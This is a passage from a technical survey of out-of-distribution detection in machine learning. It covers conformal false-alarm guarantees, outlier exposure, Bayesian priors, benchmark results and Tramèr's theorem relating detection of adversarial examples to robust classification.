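Another objection from Zhang and colleagues is weaker. They show that if the supports overlap, a wrong model of the ID density can detect a particular kind of OOD input better than the true density does. They consider this an implausible consequence of overlap, but the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives reason to expect it, because the true ID density is generally not the best score for a given q. In one experiment, they treated a trained generative model as the truth and fitted a second model to its samples. The second model was less accurate, yet it separated those samples from photographs of celebrities with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density.

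Generative models may rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones because they estimate the density badly outside the ID support, where even very small errors can reverse the ranking. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar inputs and 10,000 unfamiliar ones. A model that wrongly moves 1% of the probability to the unfamiliar inputs, spread evenly, gives each of them a probability of 0.000001, slightly more than the 0.00000099 it gives each familiar one. Every unfamiliar input then ranks above every familiar one, so the AUC is 0. Yet 99% of what the model generates is still familiar, and its average log-likelihood on familiar data is only about 0.01 below that of a perfect model.

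If the ID and OOD supports are disjoint, as Zhang and colleagues suppose, the true ID density is zero for every OOD input under any relabelling, so knowing that density exactly would allow perfect detection. This is the best defence of density scores, but it rests on an assumption about the unseen inputs that Zhang and colleagues concede nobody can test. Le Lan and Dinh doubt the assumption because adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images would make the supports overlap. Even if the supports are disjoint, the learner has a finite sample rather than the true density, and Garov and Chaudhuri's narrow gaps show that no sample is large enough for every pair of distributions with disjoint supports.

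### What needs no assumption about OOD inputs

The false-alarm rate is a different matter, because it depends only on familiar inputs, of which the learner has a sample. *Conformal* methods turn any score into a detector with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal P-Values*, describe the standard version, which sets aside n familiar inputs that played no part in training the score. For a new input x, it computes

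p-value = (1 + number of set-aside inputs that score no higher than x) / (n + 1),

where a low score suggests an outlier, and it flags x if the p-value is at most α. With 999 set-aside inputs and α = 5%, it flags x if at most 49 of them score as low as x or lower. A new familiar input is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it lands in the lowest 50 is 5%. This holds for any ID distribution and any score, however badly someone trained the score.

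The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible set-aside samples, so a company that has only one sample may get a higher rate. About one in twenty samples of 999 examples gives a true false-alarm rate above 6.2%. Bates and colleagues therefore construct stricter p-values whose guarantee holds for the sample at hand, with a probability the user chooses. In their experiments, the stricter p-values sometimes detected fewer outliers.

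They also consider a bank that reviews every transaction its detector flags and wants to limit the share of flagged transactions that are ordinary. A standard procedure for choosing which p-values to act on keeps the expected share below a set level, even though all the p-values depend on the same set-aside inputs. Other methods of combining p-values can fail because of this dependence. Fisher's method, which tests whether a batch contains any outliers, has a false-alarm rate of about 20.5% instead of the intended 5% when there are three test inputs for every set-aside one and both numbers are large.

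None of this limits the miss rate. If the score were a random number, the conformal detector would still flag 5% of familiar inputs, but it would also flag only 5% of unfamiliar ones. The procedure controls the false-alarm rate, while which inputs it flags depends entirely on the score.

### Adjusting the threshold in use

Conformal methods assume that future familiar inputs follow the same distribution as the ones set aside. If that distribution drifts, for instance because a camera ages, the false-alarm rate can drift too. A natural remedy is to reset the threshold using the unlabelled inputs the detector receives in service. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proves that this remedy has a drawback. The paper is a single-author preprint, but its central bound takes only a few lines to check.

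The proof is another two-worlds argument. Suppose higher scores now indicate outliers, and the old threshold flagged the top share α of familiar scores. In one world, a share π of the familiar inputs drifts into that top range, and there are no OOD inputs. In the other, familiar inputs are unchanged, but a share π of all inputs is OOD, with scores distributed exactly like the old top range. The unlabelled scores look the same in both worlds, so the detector sets its threshold in the same way. If a share t of the scores in the top range exceeds the new threshold, the false-alarm rate in the drift world is (1−π)·α·t + π·t. Keeping this at or below α requires

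t ≤ α / (π + α·(1−π)),

and in the other world t is the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches.

With α = 10%, the detector can catch at most 92% of these OOD inputs if they make up 1% of the stream, 69% if they make up 5%, and 53% if they make up 10%. Lowering the false-alarm limit α to 1% reduces the 69% cap to 17%. Someone with labels could catch every OOD input in the second world while keeping false alarms at α. Balachandran notes that the cap applies to worst-case guarantees, and that a detector can exceed it when the actual outliers are easier to recognise.

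One way to keep the false-alarm guarantee is to assume an upper limit on π, the fraction of inputs that are OOD. If at most 10% of inputs are OOD and the detector flags the highest-scoring 9% of the stream, then even if every flagged input were familiar, the false-alarm rate would be at most 9/90, or 10%, apart from sampling error. This assumption requires no knowledge of what OOD inputs look like. However, it reduces the detector's power, because flagging 9% of the stream can catch at most 90% of the OOD inputs when they make up 10% of it.

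Some detectors also store inputs that look OOD to compare with later ones. During a long run of familiar inputs, a detector that stores a fixed share of each batch fills its collection with familiar inputs. This makes similar inputs look OOD, so the detector stores even more of them. Balachandran prevents this by comparing each input only with a fixed reserve of familiar inputs when deciding whether to store it. The resulting limit on wrongly stored inputs holds even if an adaptive adversary chooses all the OOD inputs, because the adversary can't affect how familiar inputs compare with the reserve. But the adversary can still choose OOD inputs that score like familiar ones, which the detector will miss.

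### Training on example outliers

If the best test needs q, a designer can collect examples of what q might produce. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) credits Hendrycks and colleagues with *outlier exposure*, which trains a model on carefully chosen outlier data sets so that it assigns lower likelihoods to OOD inputs. For classifiers, the usual version penalises confident predictions on the example outliers.

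The simplest version trains a second classifier to separate familiar inputs from example outliers. If the example outliers have density r and there are equal numbers of both kinds, the ideal classifier gives x a probability of r(x)/(p(x) + r(x)) of being an outlier. This probability rises with r/p, so thresholding it gives the Neyman–Pearson test of p against r. The training therefore uses r in place of the unknown q, and the detector is optimal if r = q.

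In the earlier example, a detector trained on outliers with mean 3 flags inputs above 1.645 and misses practically all outliers with mean −3. If the training set contains equal numbers of both, the ideal detector flags everything farther than 1.96 from zero and misses 14.9% of each kind. That is up from 8.8% for the first kind, but the increase seems reasonable in exchange for catching most of the second kind.

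The main argument for outlier exposure is that a designer who doesn't know q, the distribution of real OOD inputs, can train on examples from a broad distribution r and accept somewhat more misses on each kind of outlier. If q's density is nowhere more than Λ times r's, the miss rate on real OOD inputs is guaranteed to be at most Λ times the miss rate on the examples. With Λ = 20 and a miss rate of 0.1% on the examples, the bound is 2%. But Λ is infinite if OOD inputs can appear where r is zero, and it can be very large in high dimensions. If q is at most 1% denser than r along each of 3,072 independent coordinates, as many as there are numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, Λ can be as large as 1.01³⁰⁷², or about 19 trillion.

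Zhang and colleagues show how much the right outliers can help. They trained a generative model on pictures of clothing and tested whether its density separated clothing from handwritten digits. With ordinary training the AUC was 0.097. When the training also pushed down the density of digits, the AUC rose to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of the clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. The same network can therefore model clothing almost as well while separating it from digits. But it learned to do this only because it was given digits during training, so the result doesn't show how it would handle a third kind of image.

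A designer without suitable examples can construct r instead. Ren and Liu (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, try to recognise DNA sequences from bacteria missing from the training data. Background statistics strongly affect a sequence's density, so the method uses a likelihood ratio to correct for them. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* adjusts the density for an image's complexity, and Le Lan and Dinh interpret the use of an image compressor for this purpose as another choice of background distribution. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend such ratios as a principled method rather than a mere fix for density scores. The Neyman–Pearson lemma supports using these ratios, provided that the constructed r resembles the real q. Choi, Yoon and colleagues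 (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that methods whose example outliers are perturbed copies of the training data fail on certain OOD data sets.

A designer can train a score on any example outliers and still control the false-alarm rate by setting the threshold with the conformal method, using familiar inputs held out from training. This guarantee holds even if the examples don't resemble the real OOD inputs, though the detector gains power if they do. In *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers*, Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022) develop conformal methods that use known outliers both to reweight the p-values and to choose the most powerful model from a collection.

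### Bayesian uncertainty and the prior

A Bayesian model seems to need no example outliers. It starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the functions that might relate inputs to answers, and uses the training data to update it. If the functions that remain plausible give very different answers for a new input, the model's uncertainty is high and the system can abstain. This uncertainty may not grow as inputs move away from the training data, though one might expect it to.

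Whether it does depends on the prior. Suppose that the prior gives every output a variance of 1, and the only training example is an exact measurement at x = 0. For a Gaussian process, a common kind of prior over functions, the remaining variance at x is 1 − k², where k is the correlation that the prior assumes between the outputs at 0 and x. Take x = 3:

- If k = exp(−x²/2), so that outputs a few units apart are nearly unrelated, the variance is 0.9999.
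- If k = exp(−x²/20,000), so that outputs change very slowly, the variance is 0.0009.
- If the prior assumes that the function repeats every 3 units, the variance is 0.

The training data are the same in all three cases. With the prior fixed, the variance doesn't depend on the measured value, so a surprising measurement would not make the model less certain at x = 3. A designer can use more training data to choose between priors, for example by estimating how quickly the function changes. But those data come from the ID distribution, and the function may change at a different rate elsewhere.

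This dependence on the prior can also be a strength. If the prior correctly restricts the function to straight lines through zero, one exact measurement at x = 1 determines it everywhere, and the model is right to be certain at x = 1,000, however unfamiliar that input is. Bayesian uncertainty concerns whether the answer is reliable, so it is closer to the approach of Goldwasser and colleagues than to OOD detection. Like the known hypothesis class in PQ learning, the prior determines what the training data imply about inputs far away from them. A prior can also treat some functions as more plausible than others, which a hypothesis class alone cannot do.

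If the true function is drawn from the prior, Bayesian uncertainty is correct on average, even for inputs far outside the ID support. A 95% interval for the answer at any input chosen in advance contains the truth with probability 95%. This guarantee requires neither example outliers nor a batch of inputs. It no longer holds if someone chooses the input after learning the function, because they can look for an input where the true answer lies outside the interval.

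## Do the assumptions hold for trained detectors and real data?

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may perform reasonably well in practice because benchmark data have "certain good properties". One such property would be a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which is enough to make detection non-uniformly learnable. They expect this gap where inputs differ in content or style, and also in the internal representation of a suitably trained network. In experiments, detectors behave roughly as if the gap exists when the unfamiliar images are, for example, handwritten digits, but much less so when they are photographs of things similar to those in the familiar images.

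### Near and far benchmarks

The standard test suite is OpenOOD, from 2022. It pairs each familiar dataset with *near-OOD* sets, which resemble it in content or appearance, and *far-OOD* sets, which differ more (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026, *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*). For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far sets contain handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers, textures and scenes. For a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the near sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

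Besides AUC, many benchmark papers report the miss rate at the threshold where the detector flags 5% of familiar images. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) gives figures for a detector that uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. The table shows one near and one far set for each familiar dataset.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Type | Miss rate at 5% false alarms | AUC |
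|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | NINCO | near | 60.9% | 0.842 |
| ImageNet-1K | Textures | far | 18.2% | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | near | 60.1% | 0.842 |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST | far | 0.01% | 0.9997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | near | 37.3% | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | far | 0.00% | 1.000 |

At this threshold, the detector misses more than a third of the unfamiliar images, despite its AUC of 0.918. AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that would raise too many false alarms to be usable.

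The far benchmarks roughly fit Garov and Chaudhuri's assumption of a minimum distance. The near ones seem closer to the weaker assumption that the supports are disjoint, under which detection is not even non-uniformly learnable. For example, CIFAR-10 has a class for trucks and CIFAR-100 has one for pickup trucks, and the photographs in the two classes need not be far apart. In some near benchmarks the distributions may even overlap, as Fang and colleagues suspected.

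Some of the misses in older results were mistakes in the benchmarks. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Bitterwolf and colleagues that in some widely used OOD test sets for ImageNet, more than half the images show objects from ImageNet classes. A detector can reasonably accept such an image, but the benchmark counts this as a miss. Bitterwolf and colleagues cleaned NINCO by hand to avoid this problem, so the problem is unlikely to explain the 60.9% in the table.

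Balachandran found a different mistake while testing a detector on scanned documents. Memos were supposed to be unfamiliar, but they were in both the network's training data and the familiar sample used to fit the detector. The detector's AUC for memos was 0.326, much worse than guessing, and rose to 0.911 after retraining without them. Balachandran then looked for signs of the same mistake in 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. The check flagged only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set. Balachandran attributes that to the difficulty of the task, which suggests that near-OOD detection is hard even on clean data.

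### Does one detector win everywhere?

The theorems show that no detector succeeds under every OOD distribution, but one could still outperform all others on every benchmark. The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives a reason to doubt that one does, since the best test depends on the OOD density.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the widest recent comparison, covering 40 detectors on seven benchmarks. Several of the benchmarks use a classifier that judges whether a skin lesion is malignant. The unfamiliar photographs contain ink marks or colour charts, which the researchers had removed from the training set. Among the detectors that need no change to the classifier, 17 are feature-based (they use activations inside the network) and 13 are confidence-based (they use its output or its last hidden layer).

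Which family did better depended on the object. On colour charts in reddish colours similar to a lesion's, the best feature-based detector had an AUC of 0.97 and the best confidence-based one only 0.76. On ink in colours unlike a lesion's, nine of the 13 confidence-based detectors scored above 0.70, but only four of the 17 feature-based ones did. The detector that scored 0.97 on the charts scored 0.64 on this ink. These figures are somewhat optimistic for all the detectors, because Anthony and colleagues report the best setting of each.

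The experiment also contradicts the idea that inputs become easier to detect as they become less like the training data. Most detectors did better on marks that resembled a lesion than on marks that didn't. One common detector's AUC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. Recolouring the charts digitally had a similar effect, so the difference came from the colour rather than something else about the photographs. Missed detections matter in practice because the classifier's accuracy was 20 percentage points lower on images with purple ink and 9 points lower on images with black ink.

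Changing the network can also change which detector is best. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) compared ten detectors on 12 networks, averaging miss rates over five OpenOOD datasets. Five different detectors came first on at least one network. Some won by as little as 0.1 percentage points, but other differences between detectors were large. On one large network, using the highest raw class score gave a miss rate of 29.8%, compared with 34.3% for the distance to nearby training examples. On another, the rates were 65.9% and 35.9%.

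Changing how the network is trained hasn't produced a method that is best in every setting either. Genç and colleagues compared four training objectives and found the ordinary classification loss the most consistent, though others were competitive in particular settings. In a comparison of 34 methods, *RankOOD* (2025) places its own method second on near-OOD data and third on far-OOD data.

### Separation in pixels can disappear in the features

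Most distance-based detectors compare *features*, the numbers a network computes from an image before choosing a label, rather than pixels. Pixel distances can be large for trivial reasons, such as a shift of the whole picture by a few pixels, and a good network learns to ignore such changes. But for these detectors, a guarantee based on a minimum distance needs that distance between features, which a gap between the original inputs doesn't ensure.

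For example, suppose an input consists of two numbers, a and b, and the correct label depends only on a. Every familiar input has b = 0. A network can label all of them perfectly using a as its only feature, so nothing in the training data penalises it for discarding b. An unfamiliar input with b = 100 is at least 100 units from every familiar input, but it can have the same feature value as one of them. No detector that uses only the feature can tell those two inputs apart.

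Li and colleagues argue that this is a basic fault of detectors built on classifiers. A feature-based detector measures whether an input has unusual features, and a confidence-based detector measures whether the network is uncertain which familiar label to choose. Neither directly measures whether the input came from another distribution. They trained a small network that distinguished airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Because the training task didn't require separating dogs from cats, their features almost completely overlapped, and a distance-based detector had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

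Anthony and colleagues give more direct evidence that the training task determines what a detector finds. They trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, and tested a detector on X-rays with a small added square. The detector found bright squares more reliably than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, the detector became better at finding dark squares.

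Confidence is also an unreliable sign of familiarity, because a familiar image can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects that could each justify a label. Networks are unusually uncertain about these photographs, and confidence-based detectors separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar photographs. Li and colleagues found that, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the standard confidence score missed an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar images across 14 networks and three unfamiliar datasets.

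They found the same problem in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It failed to flag about 95% of sentence pairs from a different dataset, which uses image captions. This may not be a failure of the system as a whole, because the captions come with the same three possible labels as the training data, and the model may well have judged many of the pairs correctly. Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should flag a change in its inputs or handle it well, since training for one can hurt the other. In their tests, outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes but cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

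### How much of the problem can a better detector fix?

Li and colleagues tested whether the features contain the information needed to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled features of both kinds of image, which ordinary detectors don't have. They attribute the oracle's remaining error to familiar and unfamiliar images having indistinguishable features, and part of the gap between the oracle and an ordinary detector to features irrelevant to the particular task.

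Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUC of a standard distance-based detector by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those directions requires examples of the unfamiliar data, and directions chosen to detect one unfamiliar dataset made the detector worse on two others.

The oracle's error falls slowly as networks get larger. Even with features from the largest network tested, a vision transformer trained on internet-scale data, its error was above 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a near-OOD dataset. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is too strong. The oracle is a linear classifier, so its boundary is flat, and a curved boundary might separate the two groups better using the same features. The experiment shows that simple detectors have a serious problem with these features, but it doesn't establish a limit for all detectors.

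Li and colleagues make a similar argument against using Bayesian uncertainty for detection. With enough familiar data, a model becomes nearly certain of its parameters, and its uncertainty can no longer indicate which inputs are unfamiliar. In their demonstration, detection got worse as the training set grew. However, they treated only the network's final linear layer as uncertain and kept the features fixed. A model with a more flexible prior, such as some Gaussian processes, can remain uncertain far from the data.

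Balachandran responds directly to Li and colleagues and largely agrees with them. In 19 settings without the benchmark mistake, covering seven datasets, a linear classifier with labels for both kinds of input reached AUCs from 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted only to familiar data matched it. The paper's title overstates some of the results. When scientific papers were the missing class of document, the labelled classifier scored 0.959 and a standard distance-based detector scored 0.862, which is lower but still useful. When the missing class was newsgroup posts about Apple hardware, the labelled classifier scored 0.882 and the detectors only 0.51 to 0.60. In that case the features contained most of the information needed to recognise the missing class, but the detectors could hardly use it.

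A detector that measures whether an input's features are unusual, rather than whether the input is unfamiliar, can still be useful if the two usually go together. The near-perfect results on handwritten digits suggest that they sometimes do. Li and colleagues accept that these detectors can do reasonably well on benchmarks, but their argument leaves no reason to expect the same performance on a new kind of unfamiliar input.

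### Measuring the gap

A nearest-neighbour detector tests the minimum-distance assumption fairly directly, because its score is the distance from an input's features to those of nearby training examples. It missed an average of 40.1% of unfamiliar images at a 5% false-alarm rate across the 12 networks and five OpenOOD datasets used by Janiak and colleagues. Let τ be the distance within which 95% of familiar test images have enough training neighbours. About 40% of unfamiliar images also have enough training neighbours within τ. If every unfamiliar image had been farther than τ from all familiar ones, the detector would have missed none.

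A smaller gap could still exist, and a larger training set might reveal it by bringing the neighbours of familiar images closer. The size needed depends on the dimension of the data, meaning the number of directions in which the network's features vary. In m dimensions, a region ten times as wide as τ contains about 10^m cells of width τ. ImageNet-1K has about 1.3 million training images, which could cover the 100,000 cells of a five-dimensional region but not the 10 billion cells of a ten-dimensional one.

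Janiak and colleagues measured this *local intrinsic dimension* from the distances between each feature vector and its 50 nearest neighbours. If the dimension is m, doubling the distance takes in about 2^m times as many neighbours. They also measured how quickly the variation within each class falls off from its widest direction to its narrowest. Networks with a lower product of the two measures generally had lower miss rates. Rescaling the features using these measures reduced one detector's average miss rate from 37.2% to 35.3%.

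However, both measures use only familiar data, so the correlation must depend partly on which unfamiliar datasets the researchers used, and it cannot bound the miss rate on other datasets.

Janiak and colleagues also measured the average separation between familiar and unfamiliar images along each direction in feature space. One network had more separation than another in many directions but was no better at detecting unfamiliar images. The average separation can be large even when the two groups overlap heavily, if a minority of unfamiliar images lie very far from the familiar ones.

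The best way to weight the directions is also unclear. The Mahalanobis distance, which many feature-based detectors use, divides each squared deviation by the usual variance in that direction. A shift of 3 along a direction with variance 9 adds only 1 to the score, while a shift of 0.3 along a direction with variance 0.01 adds 9. Anthony and colleagues found that differences in ink colour tended to lie along high-variance directions, where this detector discounts them. Li and colleagues found that weighting the directions more equally improved detection on one network, even though it described the familiar features less accurately. But Janiak and colleagues found that on another network the low-variance directions were the most useful, so equal weights would not suit every network.

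### What a good score is evidence of

If a detector misses none of 10,000 handwritten digits, an engineer can be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 0.03% of further digits from the same source. The test gives no such assurance for inputs from any other source. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained on keyboards and porcupines, plus cups and skyscrapers as examples of an "unseen" class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the unseen class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like the familiar classes.

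Large networks pre-trained on internet data may have already seen the classes that a benchmark treats as unfamiliar, even before the detector is trained. In results from before 2025, the network had often been trained only on the familiar dataset, so an unfamiliar class was new to it. Li and colleagues saw a jump in AUC on ImageNet-OOD for networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-OOD comes from. Anthony and colleagues left out models such as CLIP for a similar reason. Broad pre-training still helps someone who expects unfamiliar inputs of the kinds found online, but a high score obtained this way is weaker evidence of how well the detector handles inputs that are also new to the network.

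Researchers may also use OOD data when they set up a detector. Genç and colleagues, for example, chose between two scoring rules using OpenOOD's separate validation images, which include OOD images. This is legitimate, but it gives the designer information that the learner in the impossibility theorems doesn't have. A miss rate on fixed test images also doesn't show how the detector would perform against an adversary.

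## Is detecting an adversary's input easier than answering it correctly?

An adversary can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a classifier labels it a dog. Such an input is called an *adversarial example*. Researchers have found it very hard to train classifiers that label these inputs correctly, so many have tried to build detectors that reject them instead. Rejecting an input seems easier because the detector only has to flag that the input was altered.

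### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2022, *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*) proved that detecting altered inputs has only a limited advantage over classifying them correctly when the changes are small. The theorem covers systems that either label an input or reject it. Such a system is robust at distance ε on a familiar input x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each altered version within ε of x. A system that rejects everything isn't robust, because it must label the unaltered x correctly. A classifier that can't reject inputs is robust at distance ε only if it labels every altered version within that distance correctly.

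Anyone who has a detector that is robust at distance ε can use it to build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered input x̂, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the detector's label for that point.

Suppose the adversary moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂, and the detector is robust on x at distance ε. The search always finds a point, because the detector accepts x and x is within ε/2 of x̂. If the search finds another accepted point x′ first, x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂, and therefore within ε of x. The detector correctly labels everything it accepts within that distance of x, so it labels x′ correctly. The classifier can therefore fail at distance ε/2 only on familiar inputs where the detector fails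 at distance ε.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits either 000 or 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped digits but correct only one. Similarly, suppose a classifier's only familiar inputs are the number 0, with label A, and the number 10, with label B. A detector that accepts only these two numbers is robust at every distance below 10. No classifier is robust at distance 5, because either number could have been changed to 5.

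A similar construction works in the other direction, turning a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 into a detector that is robust at distance ε. The detector rejects an input x̂ whenever the classifier gives a different label to some point within ε/2 of it. Suppose x̂ is an altered version of x, at most ε away, and the detector accepts it with a wrong label. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so it must have the same wrong label, which means the classifier was not robust on x. The detector's accuracy on unaltered inputs, however, may be no higher than the classifier's accuracy on altered ones.

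### The cost of the search

The search in step 2 may be infeasible. If an adversary can change each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image by up to 4 levels out of 256, there are 9³⁰⁷² possible images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. For a neural network, no efficient method is guaranteed to find an image that the detector accepts. The theorem therefore doesn't produce a practical classifier, and it leaves open whether detection needs much less computing power than classification.

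But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector, since it uses the trained detector unchanged. Tramèr argues that data, not computing power, is what currently limits robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, training on adversarial examples can already produce a classifier that withstands every attack on its training images, but some attacks on new images still succeed. Nobody knows how to prevent this without more data, even with unlimited computing power. This argument relies on evidence about current methods and isn't a proof. For some artificial distributions, learning a robust classifier is possible in principle but computationally infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions, and Tramèr's theorem doesn't imply that learning a robust detector is also infeasible for them.

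### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For each one, he worked out how accurate the implied classifier would be at half the detector's distance and compared it with the best classifier known at the time. Twelve implied a better one. One detector for CIFAR-10 claimed 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best known reached 30%. Another claimed at least 74% on handwritten digits at a distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between an image of a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An adversary could therefore turn one digit into another. Tramèr describes all twelve implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, but one had an accuracy of only 7%, compared with 5% for the best known.

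If their detectors worked as well as claimed, these researchers had made a breakthrough in robust classification without mentioning it. Tramèr thinks the detectors were more likely weaker than claimed, because most of the researchers had tested them only against fixed attacks, not against attacks designed to fool their particular detector. He reports that stronger attacks later broke a number of the detectors.

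The comparison is different for certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that no change up to a given size can succeed on a particular image. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, and 33% against changes of up to 8/255. A certified detector had 37% against changes of up to 8/255, and 32% against changes of up to 16/255. The ability to reject inputs therefore roughly doubled the size of change that the system could withstand with similar accuracy, as the theorem would suggest.

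The theorem assumes that every altered input has a familiar original nearby with the same correct answer. It also needs a measure of distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, which the proof uses to show that x′ is within ε of x. Tramèr notes that this second requirement excludes adversarial stickers, whose size researchers usually measure by the number of adjacent pixels they cover. The first assumption excludes most OOD inputs. For example, a photograph of an airplane isn't a slightly altered photograph of a cat or dog, and a classifier that knows only cats and dogs has no correct label for it. Rejectron can handle arbitrary inputs, but it needs a batch of test inputs and a known class of labelling rules.

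### When the opponent chooses the OOD distribution

*On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2010) models the detection of arbitrary inputs as a game between a designer and an opponent. One application is admitting a computer system's legitimate users while keeping out intruders. The designer knows the ID distribution P exactly, so the limits in this game don't come from a shortage of data. She chooses the probability that the detector flags each input, keeping the false-alarm rate at or below δ. The opponent, who knows P and the detector, then chooses the OOD distribution Q.

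Without restrictions on Q, no detector works well. If the detector is deterministic, the opponent finds a familiar input that the detector accepts and sends nothing else, so the miss rate is 100%. The best randomised detector flags every familiar input with probability δ, which is no better than ignoring the input. Its miss rate is 1−δ, or 95% if δ is 5%.

El-Yaniv and Nisenson therefore require Q to differ from P by at least some amount Λ. One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

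D(Q‖P) = Σ qᵢ·log₂(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≥ Λ,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of input i under P and Q. If Q always produces input i, the divergence is log₂(1/pᵢ). The opponent can therefore send a single input every time only if its probability under P is at most 2^(−Λ). To send a more common input, the opponent has to mix in rarer ones, which the detector can flag.

Requiring a large D(P‖Q) instead would not help, because that divergence grows without limit as the probability of even one familiar input under Q approaches zero. The opponent could therefore send an accepted input almost every time and still meet the requirement.

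### Why a detector might flip a coin

Randomised detection can be much better than deterministic detection in this game. Suppose one input makes up 90% of P and ten rare inputs make up 1% each. Let δ be 5% and Λ be log₂(100), so that the opponent has to send the same rare input every time. A deterministic detector can flag at most five of the rare inputs without exceeding δ, and the opponent sends one of the others, so the miss rate is 100%. A detector that flags each rare input with probability 0.5 also has a false-alarm rate of 5%, but its miss rate is 50%.

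Deciding by coin flip helps less if the adversary can try again. If the detector flips a fair coin for each attempt, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is about 97%.

For a finite set of inputs, El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that the opponent never needs to use more than two different inputs. The designer can therefore compute the best randomised detector by linear programming. In their experiments with 50 inputs and δ = 5%, the randomised detectors had significantly lower worst-case miss rates than the deterministic ones until Λ became large. Both kinds did badly when Λ was small.

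Even a substantial divergence may not help the designer. In one of their examples, 16 inputs have a probability of 5% each and one has a probability of 20%. With Λ = 3, the linear program returns a detector that flags every input with the same probability. The opponent can mix one of the rarer inputs with the common one in roughly the 80:20 ratio in which P produces the two groups. If the designer shifts her limited flags towards the rarer inputs, she loses more on the common input than she gains on the rarer one.

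### When flagging rare inputs is the wrong strategy

El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that the best deterministic strategy is to flag the inputs with the lowest ID density if the opponent has enough freedom to attack rare inputs, as it does under the divergence requirement above. In the example with ten rare inputs, however, even this strategy misses all of the opponent's inputs.

Flagging rare inputs can be the wrong strategy if the opponent prefers common ones. An intruder who has watched legitimate users would probably imitate their most common behaviour. Suppose P produces input a 20% of the time and input b 80% of the time, while the intruder sends a 10% of the time and b 90% of the time. If δ is 10%, a detector that flags only a can flag it half the time, which catches 5% of the intruder's inputs. A detector that flags only b can flag it one time in eight, which catches 11.25%. Flagging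 b is better by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, since q/p is 0.5 for a and 1.125 for b. Flagging only b is best against any opponent known to send b more than four times as often as a.

### Certifying low confidence far from the data

Some researchers instead try to prove that a network's confidence stays low throughout a region of input space. If they succeed, a detector that flags low-confidence inputs will flag every input in that region, even one chosen by an adversary.

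Standard networks often become more confident as inputs move away from the training data. ReLU networks, which include almost all standard image classifiers, compute functions made up of linear pieces. An input moving away from the training data in a straight line eventually stays on one piece, where the differences between class scores usually grow in proportion to the distance. If there are two classes and the difference grows by 0.1 per unit of distance, the network's confidence after 100 units is 99.995%.

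*Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) prevents this by combining the classifier with two density models, one fitted to in-distribution (ID) inputs and one to example outliers. Where the outlier density is much higher, the system gives all M classes nearly equal probability. Both models are mixtures of Gaussians, and every Gaussian in the outlier model is wider than every Gaussian in the ID model. The outlier density is therefore much higher far from the data, and Meinke and Hein derive an explicit distance beyond which no class has a probability above (1+ε)/M. For ten classes and ε = 0.1, that limit is 11%.

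They also bound the confidence within a ball around any chosen input. If the ID density is at most b times the outlier density everywhere in the ball, and the system gives the two sources equal weight, its confidence there is at most

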